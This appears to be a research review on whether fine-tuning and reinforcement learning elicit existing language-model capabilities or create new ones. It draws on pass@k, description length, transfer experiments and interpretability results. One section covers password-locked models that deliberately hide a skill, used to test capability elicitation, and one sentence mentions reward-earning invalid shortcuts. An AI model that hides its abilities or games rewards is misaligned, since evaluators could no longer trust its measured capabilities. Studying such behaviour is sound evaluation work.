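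According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) raises a similar objection, that performance doesn't level off after a little fine-tuning. Lambert still thinks of post-training as elicitation. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong because post-training does much more than adjust style. These views are compatible, since a model could have latent reasoning abilities that take a lot of training to bring out.

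Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) define "superficial" more narrowly in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They retrain only a language model's final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into scores for each possible next token, to imitate a fine-tuned model. They count whatever this layer can capture as superficial. By this standard, fine-tuning for reasoning is not superficial, because retraining the final layer isn't enough to do well on GSM8K.

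In reply to Chen and colleagues, Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that retraining the final layer produces programs that are neither short nor good at the task, so the failure of this method doesn't rule out a short program of another kind. They also see no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can read. This objection would also count against Jain and colleagues' definition of a capability, although their definition allows a readout from any layer.

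Their reply to the objection about levelling off is that the amount of information needed depends on the target score. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a 545-byte program and 78.4% with one of about 150 kilobytes. Programs much longer than that brought no substantial improvement. The last six points took a program about 275 times as long, which suggests that one fine-tune can elicit a capability up to a certain score and create more of it beyond that.

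This is a sensible reply, but it leaves much of what the critics attacked undefended. The claim that a few bits are enough for a high score on many tasks is weaker than the claim that nearly all capability comes from pretraining.

### How few bits are few?

The number of bits depends on the training method as well as on what the base model has learned. In the example of Alice and Bob, the fine-tunes with EDLs of 2.5 and 125 bits could have started from the same model, used the same data and differed only in learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights. At a low learning rate, the loss may fall slowly even if the model needs only a hint. Donoway and colleagues accept this and advise researchers to keep the training method fixed when they compare models. EDL is therefore useful for comparisons within one experiment, but it doesn't give a single figure for how much a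 base model lacks.

Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't yet apply to reinforcement learning such as the 13-parameter run. It also measures predictions, which can improve without a better score. When the two smaller Qwen models trained on the 29 solutions from R1, their loss on held-out examples improved even though their reasoning scores barely rose or fell.

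Task complexity doesn't depend on any one training method, because it refers to the shortest program of any kind. But researchers can find only upper bounds on it, and these may be far too high. For the pretrained SmolLM3, the best score on GSM8K took a program of 50 billion bits, about the size of the model's own weights, so the program in effect replaced the whole model. Yet the fine-tuning data take up only about 30 million bits, and anyone who had them could repeat the training, so the true complexity is probably at least a thousand times lower than the bound.

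A short program is therefore much better evidence than a long one. If a few hundred bits are enough for a task that is hard without a model, most of what the task requires must already be in the weights. If the best known program is long, the model may lack the capability, or nobody may have found the right prompt. Researchers also can't calculate what share of the necessary information the model had, because they have no good estimate of C(T_δ), the length of the shortest program that does the task without a model.

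Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold because they see no principled way to choose one. Almost any fine-tune looks tiny compared with pretraining. The 10 million bits for IFEval are 1.25 megabytes, while Olmo 3's pretraining data is about 24 terabytes. But if a model can compress English to one bit per character, 10 million bits can hold about seventeen books of 100,000 words each, which is enough to teach a reader something about a subject.

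Donoway and colleagues' adapter experiments come closest to giving a numerical threshold. Small adapters began to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter when training elicited a capability, and at 1 bit or more when it taught one. Those figures were observed in particular experiments, and Donoway and colleagues say the theory behind them remains an open question.

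Even an agreed threshold would misclassify some short messages. Suppose a model can divide but has never come across an efficient way to find the largest number that divides two others exactly. Euclid's method divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is zero. The last divisor is the answer. At one bit per character, this description takes fewer than the 208 bits in Morris and colleagues' 13 parameters, but it would give the model a method it lacked.

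The number of bits does indicate whether the model might have found such a sentence by itself. If encoding a message with a model takes b bits, the model would write that message with probability 2^(−b). It would produce a particular ten-bit hint about once in a thousand attempts, and a particular hundred-bit hint practically never.

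## Whether the base model could already reach the answer by sampling

If a base model would write the needed hint by itself once in a thousand attempts, a patient user could get it without any fine-tuning. Li and Liu build their criterion on this idea, using the term "accessible support" for the set of behaviours a model can produce within a stated budget of sampling and search. Training counts as elicitation if it only changes how often the model shows behaviours in that set, and as creation if it adds behaviours to the set. Without a budget, almost all training would count as elicitation, because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability above zero.

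### How rewards change the odds

Li and Liu support the criterion with a formula for reinforcement learning that has to stay close to the base model. Such training maximises the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. The best possible outcome is

q*(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

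Here x is the prompt and y is a possible response. The base model gives that response with probability p₀, R is the reward for it, and q* is its probability after ideal training. The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to one. A smaller β reduces the penalty for moving away from the base model, so rewards have more effect.

Suppose a right response earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, the formula multiplies the probability of a right response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the base model is right 1% of the time, the trained model will be right 99.6% of the time. If the base model is right once in a million attempts, the trained model will be right 2.2% of the time. If the base model is never right, the trained model won't be either, because zero times 22,000 is zero.

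A rare response overtakes a common one when its advantage in reward exceeds β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between their original probabilities. The required advantage is about 0.46 in the first case and 1.38 in the second. Near this threshold, a small change in the reward or in β can make the rare response the model's usual one. A sudden jump in a benchmark score may therefore come only from reweighting responses the base model could already give.

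Supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula if the "reward" for a response is β times the logarithm of p_demo/p₀, where p_demo is how often the response appears in the examples. This reward grows without limit as p₀ approaches zero. Li and Liu treat that limit as the point where reweighting no longer describes fine-tuning well and fine-tuning begins to create capabilities.

The formula describes an ideal algorithm with access to the reward for every possible response, whereas a real one learns only from the responses it samples. If each round has eight attempts at a problem, and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a correct answer would appear about once in 125,000 rounds. Many recent training runs drop the penalty, so the formula doesn't apply to them exactly, but they still depend on what the model samples.

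### Four regimes

Li and Liu sort fine-tunes into four regimes according to how hard the target behaviour is for the base model to reach:

| Regime | The behaviour in the base model | What it takes to make it reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | common in ordinary sampling | examples or rewards that stabilise it |
| Tail reweighting | rare in one attempt, but present among many | a reward or checker that picks out the rare successes |
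| Barrier-crossing discovery | at the end of a chain of unlikely steps | a different way of making attempts, such as search, rewards for single steps, or tools |
| Unsupported | absent | new information, or a different model or training process |

Much instruction tuning belongs in the first regime. The second regime is the easiest to mistake for creating a capability, because the gains can be large. If the base model produces the same behaviour when it is sampled more times, that is evidence that fine-tuning did not create the capability.

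People most often credit reinforcement learning with discovery in the third regime. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help create capabilities, but they credit the whole system. In their view, search or interaction with an environment lets the model reach the new behaviour, and the reward then makes it common.

### Measuring reach with pass@k

The usual test of what a base model can reach is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each independent sample is right with probability p, then

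pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 0.01 probability of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is about 0.47 in 64 attempts (pass@64) and about 0.92 in 256 attempts (pass@256). If the probability is 0.000001, pass@256 is only about 0.0003, and the model would need roughly 700,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k by sampling n answers, counting the c correct ones, and calculating the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one correct answer. If two of eight answers are correct, 55 of the 70 possible groups of four contain a correct answer, so the estimate of pass@4 is 0.79.

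A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and two models can rank differently at different values of k. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. At k = 1, the first scores 50% and the second 10%. At k = 256, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores nearly 100%.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

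Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in real models. They compared Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

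In one experiment, they trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model could solve. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of those. They conclude that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach but does not teach it fundamentally new reasoning. By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, a stronger model, solved considerably more problems than its base model however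 many attempts both received.

The evidence that training doesn't expand the range of problems a model can solve by sampling is stronger than the evidence that training narrows it. After 150 steps, the drop in the table is less than one percentage point, and three of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared ended slightly above the base model at 256 attempts. The drop became clear only as training continued on the same 2,000 problems.

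*ProRL* (2025) argued the opposite. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), it claimed that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve and keeps the trained model ahead of the base model. Yue and colleagues had left open whether training on a larger scale could do this. Both findings can be true, since hundreds of steps on a small set of problems may reduce the variety of a model's answers, while a longer run on other material may add to what it can do.

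Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found some support for each side in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They took 29 school-level word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. Then they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem. It solved 60% of them within four attempts, 91% within 16 and all 29 within 64. This is a clear case of reweighting, and a fairly shallow one, because the original model was already right in 23.5% of single attempts.

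In a separate run, Du and colleagues trained another small Qwen model for 2,000 more steps after its progress seemed to have stopped. Its accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they describe as a modest gain in reasoning. But the model may already have been able to reach the new answers if sampled repeatedly, so higher accuracy in one attempt doesn't show whether the longer training created a new capability.

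### Gains hidden by losses

Pass@256 can fall even if a model has learned to solve new problems, as long as it has lost the ability to solve a larger number of old ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that standard training makes such losses likely. Training typically samples eight attempts per problem. If just one is right, the best estimate of the model's success rate per attempt is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers more alike and so reduce its chances on other problems.

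Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen model for 20 passes through the 7,500 training problems of MATH. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its single-attempt score on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its score with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve other problems at a faster rate.

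Some apparent gains in such comparisons come from chance. A model with a 0.2% probability of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. If researchers then sampled the same model another 256 times, without any training, it would solve the problem at least once about 40% of the time. Chen and colleagues analysed this noise and also ran an experiment less exposed to it, in which they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Its overall pass@256 then rose above the base model's on both difficult benchmarks.

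A model can learn from problems it never solves. The simple method described earlier learns nothing from eight wrong answers, but Chen and colleagues gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the average. This training made the wrong answers less likely and left more probability for everything else, including right answers that the model had not yet sampled.

A refined version of this method matched or beat the base model at 256 attempts on all four benchmarks. Three of the gains were between 0 and 0.4 percentage points. The fourth was 10 points on a test with 30 problems, or three more problems solved. Chen and colleagues have a good argument that a falling pass@256 does not prove that the model learned nothing, but based on their own figures, it seems to have gained little.

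### Two tokens, or a few hundred

Two papers from October 2026 instead examine how little of the trained model's behaviour the base model needs to perform as well.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, supplied only the first two tokens of the response and let the base model write the rest. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the best opening was a full stop with a blank line, followed by "Okay". It raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. A similar opening with "Alright" raised a larger Qwen model's score from 72% to 87%. The researchers chose each opening without an answer key, by looking for one that made the model's sampled answers agree with each other.

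Reinforcement learning made the same openings more common. In an Olmo run, it raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65. The model already started about one response in seven this way before the training, so it is very unlikely to have needed the training to reach the text that follows.

Wang and colleagues then traced the effect to midtraining, where "Okay" opens 83% of the artificial reasoning examples in Olmo's data. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and repeated the midtraining. When its responses started with "Chicken", the new model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text. The opening word raises the score because of the text it accompanied in training. For Llama-3.1-8B, none of the openings they tried worked well.

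The opening words of a response explain less of the gain on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 120 AIME problems, on which reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%, recovering about a third of the gain. They then ran both models together, using the trained model's choice wherever the two preferred different next tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the score rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

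The trained model contributed more than the figure of 4% suggests. The responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so it made around 250 choices in each. Most were ordinary changes of wording, and few were words such as "Wait" that people associate with reflection. Forcing "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut the score to 4.5%, and using the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement gave only 14.7%. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing the right token at a particular point, which someone could reasonably call a skill.

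Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the base model could match the trained one just by favouring its most likely responses more strongly. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, this did no better than always taking the most likely next token, and far worse than the trained model. The result is evidence against the idea that training merely exaggerates the base model's preferences, but not against Li and Liu's formula, in which the reward determines which responses become more common.

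The 4-billion-parameter model looks like a case of elicitation on the sampling test. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. The combination of the two solved 67.5%, but its lead over the base model was within the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish that reinforcement learning creates reasoning the base model could not reach.

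### Lucky guesses

A model can give the right answer without being able to solve the problem, and this becomes more likely the more attempts it gets. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of giving the right answer at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model's right answers were lucky guesses. They read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest school-level problems the models had solved, those with an accuracy below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. On AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes get right without writing any reasoning. Of the remaining hard problems, they could judge six clearly, and the base model had a sound solution to five. They also point out that the results for programming followed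 the same pattern, even though a program has to pass a whole set of tests, which is nearly impossible by guesswork.

Even so, it can be hard to say what counts as sound. One of the AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as an example of a correct response sets up the right equation, then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It also works out 437 + 468 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the answer is right. The model used a valid method but would have failed if it had made only one of the mistakes.

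Checking the reasoning by hand can make pass@k usable for mathematics, but it doesn't help with questions that have no reasoning to read. Before an election between two candidates, a model might name each as the winner half the time. Fine-tuning it on a report of the result teaches it who won, but its pass@8 on that question was already over 99%, so the test would count the fine-tune as only reweighting an answer already within reach. Multiple-choice exams, which many comparisons between models and professionals use, have the same defect. With four options, random guessing gives a pass@16 of 99%.

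One fix is to treat the whole exam as a single answer. A guesser would get 100 four-option questions right with probability 4⁻¹⁰⁰, so no feasible amount of sampling would produce a perfect paper. But even a competent model that gets each question right 90% of the time would produce one only about once in 38,000 attempts, so the evaluator would have to set a pass mark below 100%.

### How many attempts to allow

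The result also depends on k, the number of samples drawn per problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that an astronomically large k would let a model find any solution, but reply that the base models succeeded at realistic values, between 128 and 1,024. Drawing that many samples is practical, but setting the limit at 1,024 rather than 10,000 is arbitrary.

The choice of sampling budget can change whether a fine-tune counts as creating a capability or eliciting one. Suppose training raises the probability of a right answer from 0.1% to 50%. The base model's pass@16 is 1.6% and its pass@4,096 is 98%, so the same change to the weights counts as creating the capability under the smaller budget and eliciting it under the larger one.

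Li and Liu don't treat accessible support as a fixed property of a model, and they ask researchers to state their sampling method, how they judged answers, and their computing budget. This makes claims comparable, but it also means that the term "elicitation" is not very informative without the budget.

One sensible limit on the number of samples is the number of attempts the model gets during training. The model that Chen and colleagues trained had 160 attempts at each problem, eight in each of 20 passes. If the base model would probably solve a problem in 160 attempts, the training run could have found the answer just by sampling and rewarding it. If the base model would need a million, something else in training must have helped, such as practice on easier problems. This limit works only for the training problems, though, and people usually care about problems that the model has not practised.

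### Picking out the right answer

A base model that gives one right answer and 255 wrong ones is of little use to someone who can't tell them apart. Voting, which means taking the most common answer, often fails here because the right answer may be less common than a particular wrong one. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, Zhang and colleagues found at least one right answer among 16 samples on 30.0% of the AIME problems. The most common answer was right on only 16.7%, less than the 19.3% the trained model got from a single attempt.

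Yue and colleagues reply that they use pass@k to find out which problems a model can solve at all, not how useful it is. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) adds that rare correct answers are useful in practice when a program can check, rank or search through the attempts. For example, a programmer with a good set of tests can run all 256 programs and keep the one that passes.

Both replies are fair, but the second relies on a checker outside the model. Picking one answer out of 256 takes up to eight bits of information, which the checker has to supply. When nobody has a checker, as with most medical or legal advice, training the model to usually answer correctly provides something people could not have got by sampling. Such training would still count as elicitation under Li and Liu's definition if the stated budget included a way to judge the answers.

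The relevant figure for comparing a model with people is normally its success rate on the first attempt. A student hands in one paper, so a base model that needs 256 tries has not matched the student, even if it had the necessary knowledge.

### New skills made from old ones

Long tasks are the hardest cases for the criterion. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If training raises its success rate at each step to 95%, the chance becomes 36%. The model could already do each step before training, but it had almost no chance of completing the whole task.

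*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* tests this with invented systems of algebra that could not have appeared in the models' pretraining data. In one, each element is three letters, and combining two elements means adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, where A counts as 0 and the count starts again at A after Z. Combining ACZ with BBC gives BDB. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on 12,800 single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the chains that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained version solved 22.6% at least once in eight attempts. The average success rate on these was about 60%.

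That improvement is far too large to be sampling noise, because a task with no success in 128 attempts probably has a success rate below 2.3%. As the explanation predicts, the final success rates also correlated with the product of the single-step success rates, at between 0.69 and 0.96. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies skills for single steps and creates skills for whole tasks.

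Their own example shows how much this depends on k. A model that is right 30% of the time at each of five steps completes the chain 0.24% of the time, and improving each step to 70% raises this to 17%. They describe the first model as failing in all 128 attempts, but by the formula for pass@k, it would have a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. A five-step task is therefore still within reach of heavy sampling, but a twenty-step task may not be.

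*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) allowed 1,024 attempts. Its test problems were too long to solve by the basic steps within the length limit, so the model had to find shortcuts. Complete solutions to the hardest problems were still practically out of the base model's reach, but after reinforcement learning the model found them reliably within 16 attempts. The researchers also audited the written solutions, because some shortcuts could have been invalid moves that happened to earn the reward. This is better evidence than most that fine-tuning created a capability, although it comes from a controlled setting and covers only 80 problems, 16 at each level of difficulty.

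If a checker could confirm each step, the model with a 50% success rate per step would need about two tries per step, or 40 in all, to complete the 20-step task. A defender of the elicitation view can therefore reply that the base model could already do the task if allowed to search step by step instead of writing whole solutions. But the checker would have to tell right steps from wrong ones, and for many tasks that is most of the difficulty.

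Ordinary usage favours counting the composed skill as new. Someone who can play each bar of a sonata correctly half the time can't play the sonata, and nobody would say that months of practice merely revealed that she could. Human baselines also measure whole tasks, which people complete without an examiner correcting each step. If the question is when AI could first do what those people did, training that joins unreliable steps into a reliable performance has added something, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

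## Whether the gain spreads beyond what was trained

Sampling a base model shows what it could do before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's performance on tasks it wasn't trained on is also evidence of what the base model could do. If training on algebra also makes a model better at geometry, the training data can't have supplied the geometry, so the model probably had it already. Similarly, a rusty French speaker recovers more French than she practises because she already knew the rest.

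But a real new skill should spread too. We say someone has learned arithmetic, and not just a list of sums, because she can do sums she has never seen. A student who learns to check her working may improve in every subject.

Researchers have used broad gains as evidence both that fine-tuning creates capabilities and that it reveals existing ones. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), reinforcement learning on games raised models' algebra scores by 21.8%, and the paper takes such results as strong evidence that training develops transferable reasoning. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, also saw gains spread to mathematics, programming and science, but took this as a sign that the models already had those abilities.

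The games result fits the second reading at least as well as the first. The models did poorly at the games themselves and stopped improving early. If the games had taught a skill that helps with algebra, that skill should have helped with the games too, unless something else was limiting the models. The paper suggests that the difficulty of learning spatial reasoning from text may have limited them.

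### Comparing the gain with the data

A broad gain is easier to interpret if we know how broad the training data was. When a model is trained on one narrow task and improves at many, the facts and methods specific to the other tasks must have come from the base model. Fine-tuning can only have created something the tasks share, such as a habit of checking or a readable way of giving answers. Training on the single problem about a sail is an extreme case.

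A model that improves only at the narrow task it was trained on is more likely to have learned something new, although it may have learned a trick instead of a skill. A broad gain from broad data is weak evidence either way, because the data could have taught each task separately.

The first two patterns can appear in the same fine-tune. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used reinforcement learning to train copies of a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters. Each copy trained on 5,000 problems from one field, and they tested it on all four fields. These are the gains in percentage points:

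| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The logic problems are about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Training on them improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did, though they can't have taught it much algebra. Mathematics problems raised the logic score only from 21% to 30%, while logic problems raised it to 98%. Training on logic therefore seems to have elicited an existing ability in mathematics and created a new one in logic. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that pretraining included a lot of mathematics but few logic puzzles of this kind.

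Some of the spread is probably just better answer formatting. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The copies started between 8% and 11%, presumably because many of their outputs contained no usable answer. Training on mathematics raised the score to 19.6%, but that is still worse than guessing, so it hardly counts as a gain in science.

Du and colleagues separated format from accuracy. Training a small Qwen model on school word problems raised its MATH-500 score by 13 points when answers had to be in the required format, but by only 3 points when any format was accepted.

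Learning the answer format is a less plausible explanation for the logic score. The copies trained on other fields had presumably also learned to give readable answers, but the best of them scored only 33% on the logic test. The other 65 points required training on logic problems.

Cheng and colleagues found the same split with 3,000 problems from each of six fields. Models improved meaningfully at logic, predicting program output, and reading tables only when trained on the field being tested, and the researchers think reinforcement learning probably taught new skills there. They continued each run until its scores levelled off, so that the model would have finished learning to follow instructions. Models trained on all six fields could also solve logic-grid puzzles that their base models could not solve in repeated attempts, which strengthens the case that training created a new capability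 there.

### Measuring breadth

Researchers measure breadth in different ways. *Gym-V* (2026), which covers visual tasks, defines the transfer breadth of training on a task s as

B(s) = Σ max(0, Δ)

where Δ is the change in score on each task tested, and the formula counts a loss as zero. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) instead averages the changes on the other tasks, including losses.

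Whether a gain looks narrow can depend on how its spread is measured. In the negotiation experiments, training a model to haggle in a simulated marketplace raised its score there from 0.174 to 0.838, with an average effect of roughly zero on five other environments. One of those five also involved haggling over prices, and the model's score on it rose from 0.318 to 0.502, so its scores on the other four must have fallen by about 0.05 on average. The formula in *Gym-V* would give those five environments a breadth of at least 0.18.

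Losses make the criterion harder to apply, because a fine-tune can teach a useful skill along with a habit that hurts performance on other tasks. In *OpenVisTool* (2026), training a model to use image tools on visual search tasks alone cut its score on a task involving web pages and HTML from 42.0 to 21.6. Yet training it only on graphical interfaces raised its visual search score by 14.1 points. A model could learn something general and still show no broad gain if a harmful habit cancelled the benefit.

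Training on all five domains in *OpenVisTool* gave the best average score and the best score in four of the domains. The gain was broad, but so was the training data, so the result doesn't show which skills the base model already had. Varied data may also be better for teaching a general skill from scratch. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) cites research in which generalisation depended more on the number and variety of training tasks than on the number of examples per task.

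### A test with a known answer

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning on password-locked models, which are known to have a skill they do not normally show.

For tasks with long answers, such as programming and competition mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer is less informative and easier to memorise. Demonstrations from one field also restored hidden skills in others, and usually worked about as well across all the hidden fields as demonstrations drawn from all of them, though this varied more for multiple-choice questions.

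This broad gain from very narrow data is what one would expect if the skills were latent. But the experiment tests only half of the criterion, since it doesn't show that newly created skills fail to spread. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that the hidden skills in their models may be more prominent than those that real models fail to show. Recovering a naturally latent skill might take more demonstrations and restore fewer other skills.

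### A thin layer over an old skill

Jain and colleagues looked inside fine-tuned networks to see what had changed. They used small models whose abilities they knew. For some, they wrote a program and compiled it directly into the weights. They trained others on strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, they pretrained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, then fine-tuned it to count the letter b.

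In some of the fine-tuning data, every string was built with exactly one more b than a, so the model could take a shortcut by counting the a's and adding one instead of counting the b's. When pretraining had included very little counting of b's, the model did well on strings with this pattern and badly on strings without it.

Three checks suggested that the old skill of counting a's was still there, with a small addition on top:

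- Deleting just 5 to 15 neurons (the network's individual units) improved the model's counting of a's and worsened its performance on the new task.
- A linear readout could still recover the number of a's from the model's inner layers.
- When Jain and colleagues retrained the model on its original task, it counted a's perfectly after about 3,000 steps. A model that had previously learned only to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

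The gap in the last comparison is smaller than one might expect if the skill were fully intact. Recovery took far fewer steps, between 100 and 1,000, when pretraining had included counting b's and the model therefore had less need of the shortcut.

The researchers repeated the readout and retraining checks on models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Within 30 steps, between 44% and 88% of the models' stories had a twist, depending on how the researchers had tried to remove the ability, compared with 31% for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. That model had caught up by 3,000 steps, so comparing only the final scores would have missed the difference.

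A gain can also be narrow because the model has learned a new use for an old ability, as in the counting experiment. A model that counts a's and adds one has neither revealed nor acquired an ability to count b's. Testing it on strings where this shortcut fails exposes the difference.

Fine-tuning created the ability to count b's in some runs. Even when the model had very little practice in pretraining, it learned to count them properly if some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern and the learning rate was high enough. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning rarely changes underlying capabilities, but this applies best to fine-tuning with low learning rates. They used a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, and the old skill survived better at the lower rate.

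### Thirteen new features

A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks down the activity in a layer of a model into thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers interpret each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used this tool to follow a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The researchers scored each feature by how strongly and selectively it responded to words associated with reasoning. The scores of thirteen features began near zero and rose steadily over 58 training steps. The paper presents this rise as direct evidence that reinforcement learning built new reasoning behaviours from scratch.

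The examples in the paper make this conclusion doubtful. One feature responds to "The final answer is", another to "we can write", and a third to phrases that begin a step, such as "Identify the condition". A base model pretrained on mathematical text can surely write such phrases. A feature that is almost inactive early on may correspond to something the model could do but rarely did.

The researchers also trained the autoencoder on the final model, so it may describe that model's activity better than the base model's. The base model could have represented the same behaviour in a way that the autoencoder did not capture.

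Nor do more new features mean a better model. The researchers trained separate copies on problems that the base model solved in all eight attempts (easy), some of them (medium) or none (hard), and counted the features that emerged in only one of the three:

| Training problems | New features found only with this training | Average score on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | – | 30.9% |
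| easy | 5 | 33.6% |
| medium | 4 | 38.1% |
| hard | 35 | 31.9% |

The hard problems produced by far the most new features and the smallest improvement. Some of those features responded to little more than the letters that label points in geometry.

Du and colleagues avoided the problem with the autoencoder by training a single one on the base model and all later checkpoints together. Only about ten features changed substantially, and those that grew mostly marked arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the starts of steps. When they strengthened these features in the base model, the share of answers that were both right and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. When format was ignored, accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 33.3%, which could be due to chance.

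They also identified a set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Switching these off in a trained model cut its GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%. But forcing them on in the base model added only 6 points, compared with about 34 from training, so the features are evidently not enough to produce the skill on their own.

To show that a new feature brings a new capability, researchers would need to find problems that the trained model solves but the base model can't, even with repeated sampling. They would then need to show that the trained model stops solving those problems when they switch the feature off.

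### The same chess games in two layouts

A fine-tune can also fail to bring out a skill that the model has, sometimes for a reason as minor as the layout of the data. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) describes experiments on the chat version of GPT-3.5 with two kinds of prompt. One kind gave all the moves so far in a single block of standard chess notation, and the other presented the game as a conversation with one move per message. The author fine-tuned the model to choose good moves with each kind of prompt, keeping the training data otherwise the same, and measured how often it then made illegal moves.

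The results fell into two clusters, one for each layout. Before fine-tuning, the wording of the single-block prompts made a large difference. Fine-tuning mostly removed that difference, and the resulting models tended to choose the same moves. Models fine-tuned on the conversational layout still made illegal moves more often. An evaluator who tried only that layout would have underestimated the model's chess ability even after fine-tuning.

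The better layout may not have shown the model's full ability either. Another version of GPT-3.5, designed to continue text instead of chatting, was more reliable than any of the fine-tuned chat models. It made illegal moves 0.1% of the time as White and about 0.25% as Black.

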